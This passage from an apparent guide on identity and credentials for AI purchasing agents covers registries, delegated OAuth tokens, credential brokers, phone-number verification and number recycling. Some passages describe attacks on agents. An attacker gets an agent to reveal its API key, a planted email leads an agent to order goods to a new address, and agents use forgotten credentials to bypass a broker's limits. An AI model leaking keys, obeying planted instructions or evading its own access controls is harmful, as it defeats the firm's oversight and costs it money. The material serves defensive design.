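NIST's February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Drawing on those comments, NIST reported in its August post that companies using agents and companies selling identity software share its view that agents need their own identifiers, and that many vendors are building registries to hold them. The vendors' agreement is weak evidence, since they have registries to sell, but their customers' agreement counts for more because they will have to pay for those registries.

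Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, told NIST that every agent should have a unique identifier within its environment. That advice leaves open what counts as one agent, so a firm could follow it by giving its purchasing agent one identifier or twenty. Spruce Systems also wants the organisation that owns an agent to manage the agent's keys centrally and to maintain clear links to accountable people where the situation requires it. A register makes both much easier, however the firm counts its agents.

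The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has used a new online hub to release a summary of the comments. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE will now publish material and review feedback on a rolling basis, without a fixed comment period. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) On 27 October, NIST published its promised post on the principles behind durable agent design, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The NCCoE also plans a project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents, which Galluzzo was still describing as planned in November. A firm setting up a register now therefore has commercial products and general principles to work from, but no tested NIST design to copy.

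### How many organisations keep track of their agents

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked organisations about software identities and agents for its 2026 Identity Threats & Defences Survey. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 74% were deploying AI systems that need credentials to operate on their own, and 76% said their non-human identities of all kinds had grown in number. No single safeguard for agents, such as human approval, a sandbox or an audit trail, was used by more than 40% of organisations.

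ITPro doesn't say how many organisations answered or name any sponsor, so readers can't judge how precise the percentages are or who might have wanted a particular result. The finding about safeguards does not mean that 60% of organisations have none, since one may rely on human approval and another on audit trails. ITPro also says that 5% of security leaders at organisations that already use agents don't know whether they have any running, which can't be quite right. The true share with agents they don't know about is probably higher than 5%, because a leader who wrongly believes there are none would answer "no" rather than "don't know".

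The survey's figures on old keys are more persuasive, because security staff have little reason to make themselves look worse than they are. Any error probably understates the problem. According to ITPro, 92% of organisations fail to replace machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, though that presumably includes some that miss the target for only some of their keys. 59% replace fewer than half of them each quarter, and another 15% say they don't know how often they replace them. SANS attributes the delays to fear that a new key will break a running service. A register could reduce that fear by showing which agents use which accounts.

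Surveys by vendors need more caution. Okta, which sells identity software, found that 85% of respondents considered identity and access management important to their security, up from 79% a year earlier, and that 78% named control over non-human identities as their main security concern. Both results help Okta's sales. A vendor chooses the questions, may recruit respondents from its own customers, and can decide which answers to publicise. The year-on-year rise is more useful than either percentage alone, provided that Okta asked similar people the same question both times. Answers about what an organisation does are also more informative than answers about what it considers important, since almost all security managers will say that security is important.

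None of these figures measures how many agents have a sponsor, an expiry date or a list of outside accounts. The closest is the share of organisations that Otsuka and colleagues report as treating agents as identities in their own right, but an agent can have its own identity without anyone being accountable for it. An organisation can check its own position without a survey by listing the mailboxes on its domain, the numbers on its phone bill, the keys issued by its software suppliers and the users on each of its trade accounts, then looking for any it cannot trace to a member of staff or an entry in the register.

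## Issuing credentials and limiting what they open

Once the purchasing agent has a register entry and a sponsor, the firm can issue the agent's credentials. The small hinge supplier has only a login page, so the agent needs a password there. Suppose the firm also buys from a larger wholesaler that lets customers' programs place orders through an interface called an API. The wholesaler might accept a fixed key, a short-lived token that the agent obtains under its own identity, or a delegated token that names both the agent and the office manager. The choice affects how much a thief could do with a stolen credential and what the wholesaler's log would record.

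### Fixed keys

An API key is the easiest credential to set up. The firm generates one on the wholesaler's site and copies it into the agent's settings. When the wholesaler receives a request with the key, it finds the firm's account and carries out the request without checking anything else. A contractor who once saw the settings file can therefore use the key as easily as the agent can. According to NIST's August post, such keys also give broad access to a service and often end up unprotected in logs.

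In March 2026 an attacker stole a key of this kind from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, and a flaw in the software that controlled them silently switched off its login check. The attacker found the machine and asked an agent to reveal its key. Over three weeks the attacker spent about $600,000 worth of AI credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use large volumes and produce odd error messages, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

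### Tokens that expire

To get a short-lived token, the agent's program proves its identity to a login service that the wholesaler trusts. It might use a SPIFFE certificate or a private key that never leaves the firm's server. The program then requests permission to place orders. If the login service confirms that purchasing-01 may do so, it issues the token, a short signed text containing the agent's identifier, the permission and an expiry time.

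The signature is a number that the login service calculates from the text with its secret key. The wholesaler checks it with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. The agent attaches the token to its orders until it expires, then asks for another.

A token that leaked into last week's log is therefore useless today. But the wholesaler can check a token without contacting the login service, so after the firm cancels a token, the wholesaler may keep accepting it until it expires.

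This token names only the agent, which suits work the agent does on its own authority, such as checking stock levels every night. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each agent's own permissions to stay separate from those it exercises for a person. For example, the firm could let the agent look up prices by itself but require the manager's authority for a purchase.

### A delegated token, field by field

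A delegated token also names the person. This simplified one permits an order of up to forty hinges, with the expiry time written out for a human reader:

```
{
  "iss": "wholesaler-login",
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-01" },
  "aud": "wholesaler-orders",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "order", "item": "hinge", "max_quantity": 40 }
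  ],
  "exp": "7 December 2026, 10:00",
  "jti": "order-token-5831"
}
```

| Field | What it records | How the wholesaler uses it |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The login service that signed the token | Rejects tokens from services it doesn't trust |
| sub (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using | Checks that she may buy for the firm |
| act (actor) | The agent that is making the request | Logs that purchasing-01 placed the order |
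| aud (audience) | The service that the token is for | Rejects tokens meant for another service |
| scope | The general permission | Allows new orders but no change of delivery address |
| authorization_details | The specific permission | Rejects an order for 400 hinges |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working | Rejects it after ten o'clock |
| jti (token ID) | The token's serial number | Can recognise a token that it has already seen |

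If the login service left out the "act" field, the token would still work, but the wholesaler's log would show the office manager placing the order herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and says agents should instead act "on behalf of" people, with both identities in the token. An agent that uses her login also impersonates her, and an extra field can't fix that because the agent never gets its own token.

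*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the IETF standard that defines the "act" field, allows both practices. A supplier can therefore support the standard and still issue tokens that hide the agent, so the firm should ask to see a sample log entry. The standard also defines a "may_act" field, which can record in advance who may act for a person.

Services also differ in how they record the agent. McGuinness (2026) notes in the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards define no consistent way to record it across different types of token. The firm may find its agent clearly identified in one supplier's log but not in another's.

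The "authorization_details" field adds to the log the most that the agent could order, which the two names don't show. It still doesn't prove that she chose the limit of forty, since the agent may have asked for it and she may have approved it without reading.

### Having the manager sign the permission herself

With an ordinary delegated token, the wholesaler relies on the login service to confirm that the manager agreed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the manager sign the permission herself, so that any service can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for and what that person has allowed.

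Their design uses separate tokens for the person, the agent and the permission. The manager logs in to an OpenID provider, the kind of service behind a "sign in with" button, and receives the usual token about herself. She registers the agent with the same provider, which issues a token with the agent's identifier and, if useful, a description of its abilities. She then signs a delegation token that states the agent's limits and when the permission expires. This token refers to the other two, for example by including a fingerprint of each, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. The wholesaler checks all three tokens before accepting an order.

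If the agent ordered 400 hinges and the manager denied allowing it, the wholesaler could produce the limit she had signed. That is better evidence than a log entry, provided the agent can't use her signing key. An agent that runs on her laptop with access to all her files might be able to use the key to sign its own permission.

South and colleagues use an invented medical case to show how the agent's description could help. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it all the access a doctor would have. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's token had recorded this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. That would work only if the description was accurate and the portal's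 software used it.

### Limiting a token to one order

The "authorization_details" field comes from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request permission for one particular action. In an example rule from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice agent can make a payment only if it is acting for an accounts analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a calculated risk score is below 70. An outsider who misled this agent could trigger only small payments to approved suppliers, although these could add up.

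The limits a user sets on an agent can fail to reach the service that should enforce them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a review by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to a contact named Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token that grants permission to "send mail" without specifying the summary or the recipient. The mail service accepts the token as valid, so the agent can send anything to anyone.

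Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a condition on sets:

effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy permits

For the furniture firm, the set on the right contains orders for up to forty hinges. If the wholesaler ignores the detailed field, the set on the left contains orders of every size, so the condition fails. The firm then has to enforce the limit itself before the request leaves its system.

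South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent can reach, through rules that conventional software can enforce. Muse's handling of Robb's minimum price suggests that telling the agent to "buy only what the workshop needs" is no substitute for such rules. South and colleagues say an AI model could turn a plain-language instruction into rules for the user to review. That makes the rules easier to write, but a user who can't read them may miss a mistake.

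The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it does the task. To count hinges for a block of flats, the purchasing agent could read the parts lists on the firm's computer or upload the architect's drawings to an outside service. Only the upload requires permission to share a client's documents. Zhou and Zhang argue that a system should compare such plans before it grants any permissions, because even the narrowest set that allows the upload is wider than the task requires.

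The login service can automatically grant a separate token for each order below the cap and ask the manager only about larger orders. South describes a standard for such requests, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The manager gets a message on her own device, and the agent continues with other work while it waits. The agent can't approve the request, although it may supply the description she reads.

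### When the agent hands work to another agent

The purchasing agent might start a helper to order the hinges while it deals with the boards. If it passes the helper its own token, the helper gets all its permissions, and the wholesaler can't tell which of them placed an order. South describes a safer procedure, in which the purchasing agent presents its token to the login service and requests a narrower one that lets the helper buy hinges but not boards. The manager remains the subject of the new token, but the helper becomes the actor, and a second "act" field inside the first can record the purchasing agent.

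The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions shrink at each handover and never exceed those of the person or system that delegated them. It also recommends limiting the number of handovers and having delegation tokens expire within seconds to minutes. If someone withdraws a permission, every permission derived from it should stop working too.

That last rule is hard to follow when holders can pass on tokens without involving the login service. In the Macaroons and Biscuits formats, the holder of a token can add a restriction, such as "hinges only", without contacting the issuer. This avoids a delay at every handover, and a later holder can't remove the restriction. But the issuer may not know how many narrower copies exist or who has them. South finds no clear, immediate way to cancel them all. He suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so the agent can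 do only a little damage before a late cancellation arrives.

Agents can each stay within their own limits and together exceed the limit the manager intended. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. If both do, the user ends up with two items. Similarly, the furniture firm's twenty copies could each place a permitted order for the same forty hinges. To prevent this, they need a shared record of how many hinges remain to be bought. Each copy must check the record and reserve its share in one indivisible step, or two copies could claim the same hinges.

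Retries cause similar trouble. If the wholesaler doesn't answer in time, the order may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software can resend the same request with the same reference number, and a well-designed service will recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead split the order into two lots of twenty, which look like new requests. Cancelling the agent's permission then blocks another attempt but doesn't show whether the original order went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the hinges reserved until the service confirms the outcome.

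The firm can avoid most of this by letting the helpers search for products and draft orders while allowing only one agent to buy. Orders for hinges would take a little longer, but the delay would hardly matter.

### How long a stolen credential is useful

The number of requests a thief can make with a stolen credential is the request rate multiplied by how long the credential keeps working. A fixed key works until someone notices the theft and cancels it, whereas a token also stops working when it expires. If a thief sends 60 requests a minute with a fixed key, and the firm discovers the theft and cancels the key after 10 days, the thief will have made 864,000 requests.

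| What the thief has | Time available | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed key | 10 days, or 240 hours | 240 × 60 × 60 = 864,000 |
| A one-hour token | At most 1 hour | At most 60 × 60 = 3,600 |
| A one-hour token and the means to renew it | 240 hours | 864,000 |
| A one-hour token that permits one order | At most 1 hour | At most 1 order |

The one-hour token cuts the thief's requests by a factor of at least 240. At the same rate, the three weeks in METR's case would have allowed about 1.8 million requests.

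A stolen credential can be expensive even if it expires after an hour. In February 2026, someone used a stolen Google key to run up charges over two days for a team of three developers in Mexico, according to one developer's account in Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. If the charges accumulated evenly, they came to about $1,700 an hour, so a thief with a one-hour token could have cost the team more than nine months of normal bills. A spending limit would have helped them more than a short token lifetime alone.

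A short lifetime doesn't help if the thief can also renew the token. Login services often issue a second, longer-lived credential called a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in every hour. If the agent stores both in the same file, a thief who copies it can get 240 one-hour tokens, one after another, each good for 3,600 requests, for the same total of 864,000. Stealing the private key that the agent uses to prove its identity has the same effect. The firm has to protect the refresh token or private key more carefully than the access token, and cancel it first after a theft.

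A token can be tied to a key that the thief doesn't have. An ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever presents it. With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the agent's program creates a pair of matching keys and keeps the private one. The login service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short note with the time and the address it is contacting. The wholesaler checks that the signature matches the fingerprint, so a thief who found the token in a log can't use it. The login service can tie a refresh token to the same key.

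South notes that a security standard for high-risk services such as bank transfers requires key-bound tokens, but these tokens offer little protection against an attacker who controls the agent's machine. METR's attacker had added their own login key to keep access to the machine, and could probably have used any private key stored there. Hardware can stop an attacker from copying the private key, but not necessarily from using it while connected to the machine. The key also doesn't help if someone misleads the agent, because the agent will sign the resulting request itself.

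### Keeping keys away from the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and uses them for the agent. The purchasing agent sends the broker a request for forty hinges without attaching a key. The broker identifies the agent, checks the order against the firm's rules, adds the wholesaler's key and forwards the request. It then returns the wholesaler's answer without the key. Because the agent never has the key, it can't reveal it to someone who asks.

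A broker is also useful with older services. South describes a gateway that accepts a detailed token from an agent and exchanges it for the plain API key that a service expects. The firm could use such a gateway to enforce its forty-hinge limit at a supplier that doesn't support delegated tokens. The supplier would see only the firm's key, but the firm's log could record the agent, the manager and the order.

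A misled agent can still ask the broker to act. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider planted instructions a highly realistic threat in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, because the attacker needs no direct access to the agent. An email might persuade the purchasing agent that the workshop needs 400 hinges sent to a new address. The broker would correctly identify purchasing-01 and, without a rule on quantities or addresses, add the key and send the order. Even with such rules, an email could persuade the agent to buy 40 hinges that the workshop doesn't need.

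A broker can catch more of these mistakes if a person approves the exact action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a research system in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. The program that holds the credentials then performs only an operation that matches the description. Because the user has to read each description, the firm should reserve this approval step for large or unusual orders.

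A broker would have prevented METR's agent from revealing the key, but the attacker could still have sent requests through the broker from the compromised machine. A daily spending cap in the broker would then have limited the loss even though the key itself had no limit.

The broker itself becomes a valuable target, since it may hold the keys for every agent in the firm. It also has to stop requests when its checks fail. The Coalition for Secure AI requires this of gateways for highly capable agents, with a safe fallback such as asking a person. The control software in METR's case instead left the agents open to anyone when its login check failed.

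The agent must also have no way around the broker. NIST warns that agents can find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If the wholesaler's original key is still in an old settings file, the agent might use it to order directly, without the broker's limits. The firm should replace that key when it installs the broker and store the new one only in the broker.

### NIST's guidance on protecting tokens

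A thief who steals a login service's signing key can forge tokens in anyone's name, with any permissions and expiry time. *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) reports that foreign attackers used a single stolen signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but business and government systems accepted its signatures because of faulty checks, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026).

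That theft was one of two incidents behind Interagency Report 8587, which NIST and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published in final form on 15 September 2026. They recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour and that services reject expired ones. They also say that nobody should write tokens to logs, and that every token must have an audience field, so that a token for the wholesaler doesn't work at the phone company.

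The report is stricter about signing keys. Organisations should replace them at least every 90 days for high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most harm, and within a year elsewhere. A thief with a signing key can impersonate every user for as long as services trust it, which could be months, so secure storage is more important than frequent replacement. For systems of moderate impact or above, the report calls for special hardware or isolated storage, and keys must never remain on the servers that use them.

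The guidance is voluntary and mainly for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers. The furniture firm doesn't need its own login service, but it can ask the wholesaler how long tokens last and whether the audience check works. Mascellino notes that the guidance covers the tokens AI agents use but not the wider risks of giving agents access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines. It therefore covers token theft and forgery much more fully than cases where a misled agent uses its own valid token.

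Common practice also lags behind the available technology. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agent systems rely on detailed answers from identity systems whose use is still maturing. The firm may want a token that permits only an order of forty hinges, but the wholesaler may offer only full access to the firm's account.

The firm can't tell from successful orders whether the limits work, because an agent can complete a task without using its excess permissions. Zhou and Zhang want tests of agent systems to check which forbidden actions remain possible, as well as what agents do. With the wholesaler's agreement, the firm can run a small test of this kind before the agent places its first real order. It can try to order 400 hinges, change the delivery address, reuse a token after its permitted order and present an expired one. The wholesaler or the broker should refuse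 each attempt.

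## Giving the agent a phone number

The wholesaler accepts tokens, but the small hinge supplier texts a code to each customer who logs in, so the purchasing agent needs a phone number whose texts its program can read. Renting one is cheap. The harder problems are that some websites will reject the number and that a carrier will probably reassign it to a stranger after the firm gives it up.

### Why services ask for a number

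Services ask for a phone number so they can reach customers, let them back in when they lose their passwords, and make it expensive to open accounts in bulk. Many also text login codes to the number as a second factor.

An agent's number works well for a supplier that needs to reach its customer, provided something reads the messages. If the supplier texts that a lorry is running late, a program that only looks for login codes will ignore the text. The customer can forward every text without a code to its office manager.

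The firm can also use the number to recover the agent's accounts, as long as it keeps the number. OpenAI sends password resets by text for ChatGPT accounts opened with only a phone number, according to its *Phone only signups*. It also requires a device that has already logged in to the account, so a stranger who later gets the number can't reset the password with it alone. Many sites have no such safeguard. If a supplier offers a choice, a mailbox at the firm's own domain is better for recovery, because no carrier can reassign it.

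Bulk sign-up is the least appropriate use of an agent's phone number. Google says it sometimes asks users to prove they aren't robots before they can create an account or sign in, and that confirming by phone helps keep spammers out. Ravi, a seller of phone numbers for agents, promises in *The site texted a code and the agent has no phone* that an agent with one of its US numbers can finish the sign-up itself, so a robot can pass the kind of test Google describes.

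The test can still limit abuse by making it more expensive. A service can cap the number of accounts per phone number. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who has verified three accounts with the same number and can't open a fourth. Someone who wants thousands of accounts then needs thousands of numbers, while the furniture firm needs only one. How much this deters abuse depends on what a number the service accepts costs.

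### Internet numbers and SIM numbers

An internet number doesn't need a phone. The firm rents the number from a company such as Twilio, which receives the texts on its own servers. When a code arrives, Twilio can forward it to a web address the firm has chosen or hold it until the agent's program retrieves it. The firm can rent one number or a thousand in much the same way. The industry calls these VoIP (voice over internet protocol) numbers.

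A mobile carrier's number comes with a SIM, a chip holding a secret key that lets the carrier recognise the subscriber. The SIM can be a removable card or an eSIM, a chip built into the device that the carrier loads with the subscriber's details. The carrier sends texts over the mobile network to whichever device has the SIM. That might be an old phone in a drawer at the workshop, with an app that forwards each text to the agent. The firm then has to pay for a monthly plan and keep the phone charged, and the agent can't log in if the phone stops working over a weekend.

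### How websites tell them apart

Before texting a code, a website can send the phone number to a lookup service, which returns the carrier's name and the line type. Twilio's *Line Type Intelligence* documents a dozen types, four of which matter most here.

| Line type | What it is | At a site that accepts only mobile numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | A mobile number that can generally receive texts | Accepted |
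| Fixed VoIP | An internet number linked to a physical device, such as a home phone from a cable company | Refused |
| Non-fixed VoIP | An internet number obtained online with no device, such as Google Voice | Refused |
| Landline | A number that generally can't receive texts | Refused |

In Twilio's own example, the lookup returns "Twilio" as the carrier and "non-fixed VoIP" as the type. Websites that look up a number an agent rents from Twilio will probably get the same result.

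OpenAI, which sells agents itself, is one of the companies that refuse such numbers. Customers must verify a phone number before they can create their first API key, and they can't use an email address or an authenticator app instead. According to its help page *What does phone verification look like?*, OpenAI doesn't support landline, VoIP or premium numbers because they are "often associated with higher instances of fraud or abuse". An agent with an ordinary internet number therefore can't complete the verification.

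Anton Dek, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, explains in the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that companies that rent numbers to businesses sell thousands of them cheaply. Those numbers often carry data that identifies the company, so platforms have learned to block them. A number on a SIM from an ordinary carrier is much harder to distinguish from any other customer's.

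The lookup can also return the wrong line type. Twilio (2025) acknowledged that this occasionally happens and added a way for customers to correct it, but each correction applies only to the account of the customer that makes it. If a lookup wrongly labels the furniture firm's mobile number as VoIP, the firm may have to persuade each website separately to correct it.

### What researchers found at public text gateways

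A line-type check would be a good way to detect abusers if they mostly used internet numbers. Researchers have used public text gateways to test whether they do. These websites list phone numbers and publish every text that arrives, so anyone can give one of the numbers to a service and read the verification code online.

For *Sending out an SMS* (Reaves, Scaife and colleagues, 2016), researchers checked eight gateways for new messages every 15 minutes for 14 months and collected 386,327 texts, sent to 421 numbers in 28 countries. About two thirds of the texts contained a code. Among those the researchers could classify, more than half were for creating an account or linking an account to a new device.

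Only 35% of the numbers were VoIP and 62% were mobile, so a website that accepted only mobile numbers would have let most of them through. The numbers came from 52 carriers, which also made them hard to stop by blocking a few disreputable companies.

Blocking individual numbers would often have come too late. The median number lasted 20 days, and about 60% of the numbers were used most heavily early in that time. Researchers at Google had found that abusive numbers in their own data lasted a median of one hour, and had suggested verifying a number again some time after sign-up. But many of the gateway numbers would have passed a second check a week later.

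Reaves and colleagues also argued, less convincingly, that lookups were too expensive for all but the largest organisations. They paid half a cent per lookup, so checking a million sign-ups would have cost $5,000, though the other data they considered would have cost extra.

*Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied the same kind of website on a far larger scale, with 70.95 million texts to 17,141 numbers at 29 gateways. Nearly 80% of the texts contained a code or a link. The 5,040 numbers that lasted a week or less together received texts from all 212 popular services whose messages the researchers monitored.

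We can't estimate how many fake accounts exist from these studies. Gateway numbers are free and public, and nobody would protect a valuable account with a code that strangers can read. Reaves and colleagues warn that their proportions may not hold for text messages in general. But the gateways show that a correct code proves little, since anyone on the internet could have read it.

### The market for verified accounts

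Sellers also offer private numbers that more websites accept. Typically, the seller receives a code on a number it controls and passes the code to the buyer, who never gets the number itself. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which describes the index, identifies seventeen sellers and focuses on the ten with the most traffic. The index uses prices from four of those ten at a time.

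In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Jon Roozenbeek, who led the study with Dek, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). That is fair for the American and British prices, but the Japanese price might deter a fraudster who makes a few dollars from each account.

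The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements, though the averages can't show how much each contributes. Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so an influence campaign needs local numbers.

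Line-type checks that refuse internet numbers block many cheap attempts to verify fake accounts, but push serious abusers towards real SIM cards. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and more than 90% with another. The team attributes much of that gap to the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIMs.

Those cards often sit in SIM boxes, computer-controlled devices that hold many SIMs. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia and elsewhere arrested seven people and seized 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active cards in an operation against a network that had rented out numbers this way, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network* (2025). CyberScoop reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, traced more than 49 million accounts to the network. That is over 1,200 accounts per active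 card, though police also found hundreds of thousands of other cards, and Dek notes that one SIM can serve hundreds of platforms.

Evidence from scam texts supports the same conclusion. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), named after the number to which people in the UK forward suspicious messages, found that scammers abused British operators that issue physical SIM cards more than those that don't. Larger operators may just have more numbers to abuse, but the result gives websites little reason to trust a number because it comes with a SIM.

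A check for mobile numbers can therefore reject the furniture firm, which uses its one-dollar internet number legitimately, and accept a SIM farm. The check still helps limit bulk sign-ups because SIMs cost more than internet numbers, but it is weak evidence about any one customer.

If a website refuses the agent's number, the firm shouldn't turn to this market. Doing so would probably break the website's rules, and it would tie the supplier account to a number the seller controls. The seller could later request another code and read it.

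### Who gets the number next

Giving up a number can create the same exposure. The supply of ten-digit numbers is limited, so carriers reassign old ones. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) cites figures from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, showing that about 35 million US numbers are disconnected each year. A carrier must wait at least 45 days before reassigning a number, and can wait up to 90 days, or 365 if the number belonged to a business.

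Lee and Narayanan wanted to know what a new holder could do with a recycled number. They opened a prepaid account at both Verizon and T-Mobile, whose websites let customers browse available numbers before switching. New blocks tend to have runs of consecutive free numbers, so to find numbers likely to be recycled, they looked for blocks in which no two free numbers were within ten of each other. They picked 159 such numbers at Verizon and 100 at T-Mobile, 259 in total.

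For each number, they searched two people-finder services and tried the "forgot password" page at Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo. They stopped as soon as a page confirmed that an account existed. The results were:

- 215 of the 259 numbers had definitely belonged to someone before.
- 171 still had an account attached at one or more of the six websites.
- 100 had an account at Amazon, AOL, PayPal or Yahoo, which at the time let customers use texts both to reset the password and to pass the second factor.
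- 100 had an account at one of the six and a linked email address that had appeared in a password breach.

The sample represents the numbers a determined attacker could find rather than those an average customer would get. The researchers estimate that a Verizon prepaid customer who chose an area code and exchange at random would get a recycled number about 42% of the time. They don't know how many of the 171 accounts they could have taken over, because they never completed a reset. But they are confident they could have taken over the Yahoo or AOL accounts linked to 68 of the numbers, because those services offered no safer setting.

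A number's new owner can see the previous owner's private information without being a skilled attacker. In an interview with KrebsOnSecurity (2019), the security researcher Allison Nixon said she once tried to recover her own account with a newly bought number and found herself reading a stranger's private messages. A reader of the site got into a previous owner's Yahoo mailbox the same way. Lee and Narayanan also monitored 200 recycled numbers for a week, and nearly 10% received sensitive calls or texts meant for the previous owner.

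If the purchasing agent gets a recycled number, it may receive a stranger's bank alerts and login codes. A program that takes the code from the latest text could pick up one for the stranger's account and enter it at the supplier's site. The program should check the sender and ignore any code that the agent didn't request. The agent may also be unable to open an account because previous owners have already used the number for as many accounts as the service allows. OpenAI says this can happen on its service and currently offers no workaround except contacting support or waiting for an update.

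A company that changes its agents' numbers often creates the same trouble for itself on a larger scale. Suppose it has 1,000 agents, each of which takes a new number every month and releases the old one:

1,000 agents × 12 numbers = 12,000 numbers released in a year

If each released number still has three accounts attached, the next holders could receive codes for

12,000 numbers × 3 accounts = 36,000 accounts

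That is the most that could be misdirected. A service sends a code only when someone tries to log in or reset a password, and with a 45-day wait, about 1,500 of the released numbers would be unassigned at any given time. But the wait may not protect the company for long. Lee and Narayanan estimated that a Verizon number was reassigned about 1.2 months after it became available.

If each agent kept its number for a year, the company would release 1,000 numbers and leave 3,000 accounts exposed, a twelfth as many as if it changed numbers every month. The rent would be $13,800 a year in both cases, at Twilio's price of $1.15 a month per number. The company could avoid all of the exposure by removing each number from its three accounts before releasing it, but with monthly changes it would have to do so 12,000 times a year without a mistake.

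An agent can also lose its phone number unintentionally. Lee and Narayanan list unpaid bills, terms of service violations and inactivity among the reasons people lose their numbers, and say that Google Voice and Twilio reclaim inactive ones. An agent that logs in to a supplier twice a year might find on its second visit that the login code has gone to the number's new owner.

### What the law asks of phone companies and callers

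In the United States, the FCC already requires companies that put calls onto the phone network to take "affirmative, effective" measures to know their customers, but it has largely let them decide how. In April 2026 it proposed specific requirements. A provider would have to obtain a customer's name, physical address, government-issued ID number and an alternative phone number before starting service, according to the FCC's fact sheet. High-volume customers would also have to state what they want the service for and which IP addresses they will call from. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026) adds that providers would have to verify these details and keep them for four years after a customer leaves. The public could comment until 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer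 Rulemaking Proceeding*.

An agent has no government ID, so under this proposal it could not obtain a number by itself. The furniture firm would have to provide its own details. The rule would be harder to apply to companies that rent numbers in bulk and pass them on to other people's agents, because the provider might know only the reseller unless it required the reseller to identify its customers.

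The proposed fine is $2,500 per call, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). If a provider skipped the checks and its customer's agent made 1,000 illegal calls, the provider could owe $2.5 million. Providers would therefore have good reason to question anyone who wants an agent to make calls. They would worry less about a number that only receives codes, but its owner would still have to go through the identity check.

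Liu and Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, oppose the proposal. Their article *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* (2026) argues that it would collect vast amounts of personal information from everyone who wants a phone number without stopping unwanted calls. The Latvian case gives some support to the second point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol*, the network's numbers were registered to people from over 80 countries, so registration evidently did not keep them from criminals. The prices in Japan and Australia are evidence for the proposal, since ID rules seem to make numbers more expensive even if criminals can get around them.

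On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US numbers, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Internet-telephony providers will need new national-security certifications for this access, even if they already have it, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. An operator doesn't have to do anything itself, but it could lose its agents' numbers if the company supplying them failed to qualify.

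Other countries focus on the SIM card. Australia, India and France require buyers to prove their identity, according to *Your Code is 0000*. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass legislation against SIM farms, according to the University of Cambridge, though the law had not yet taken effect that December. A British operator that plans to use many SIM cards for its agents should check how the law defines a SIM farm, even if its purposes are honest. Russia has banned the registration of accounts for third parties. By September 2025 the sellers in the Cambridge index had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but they still sold verifications with numbers from other countries.

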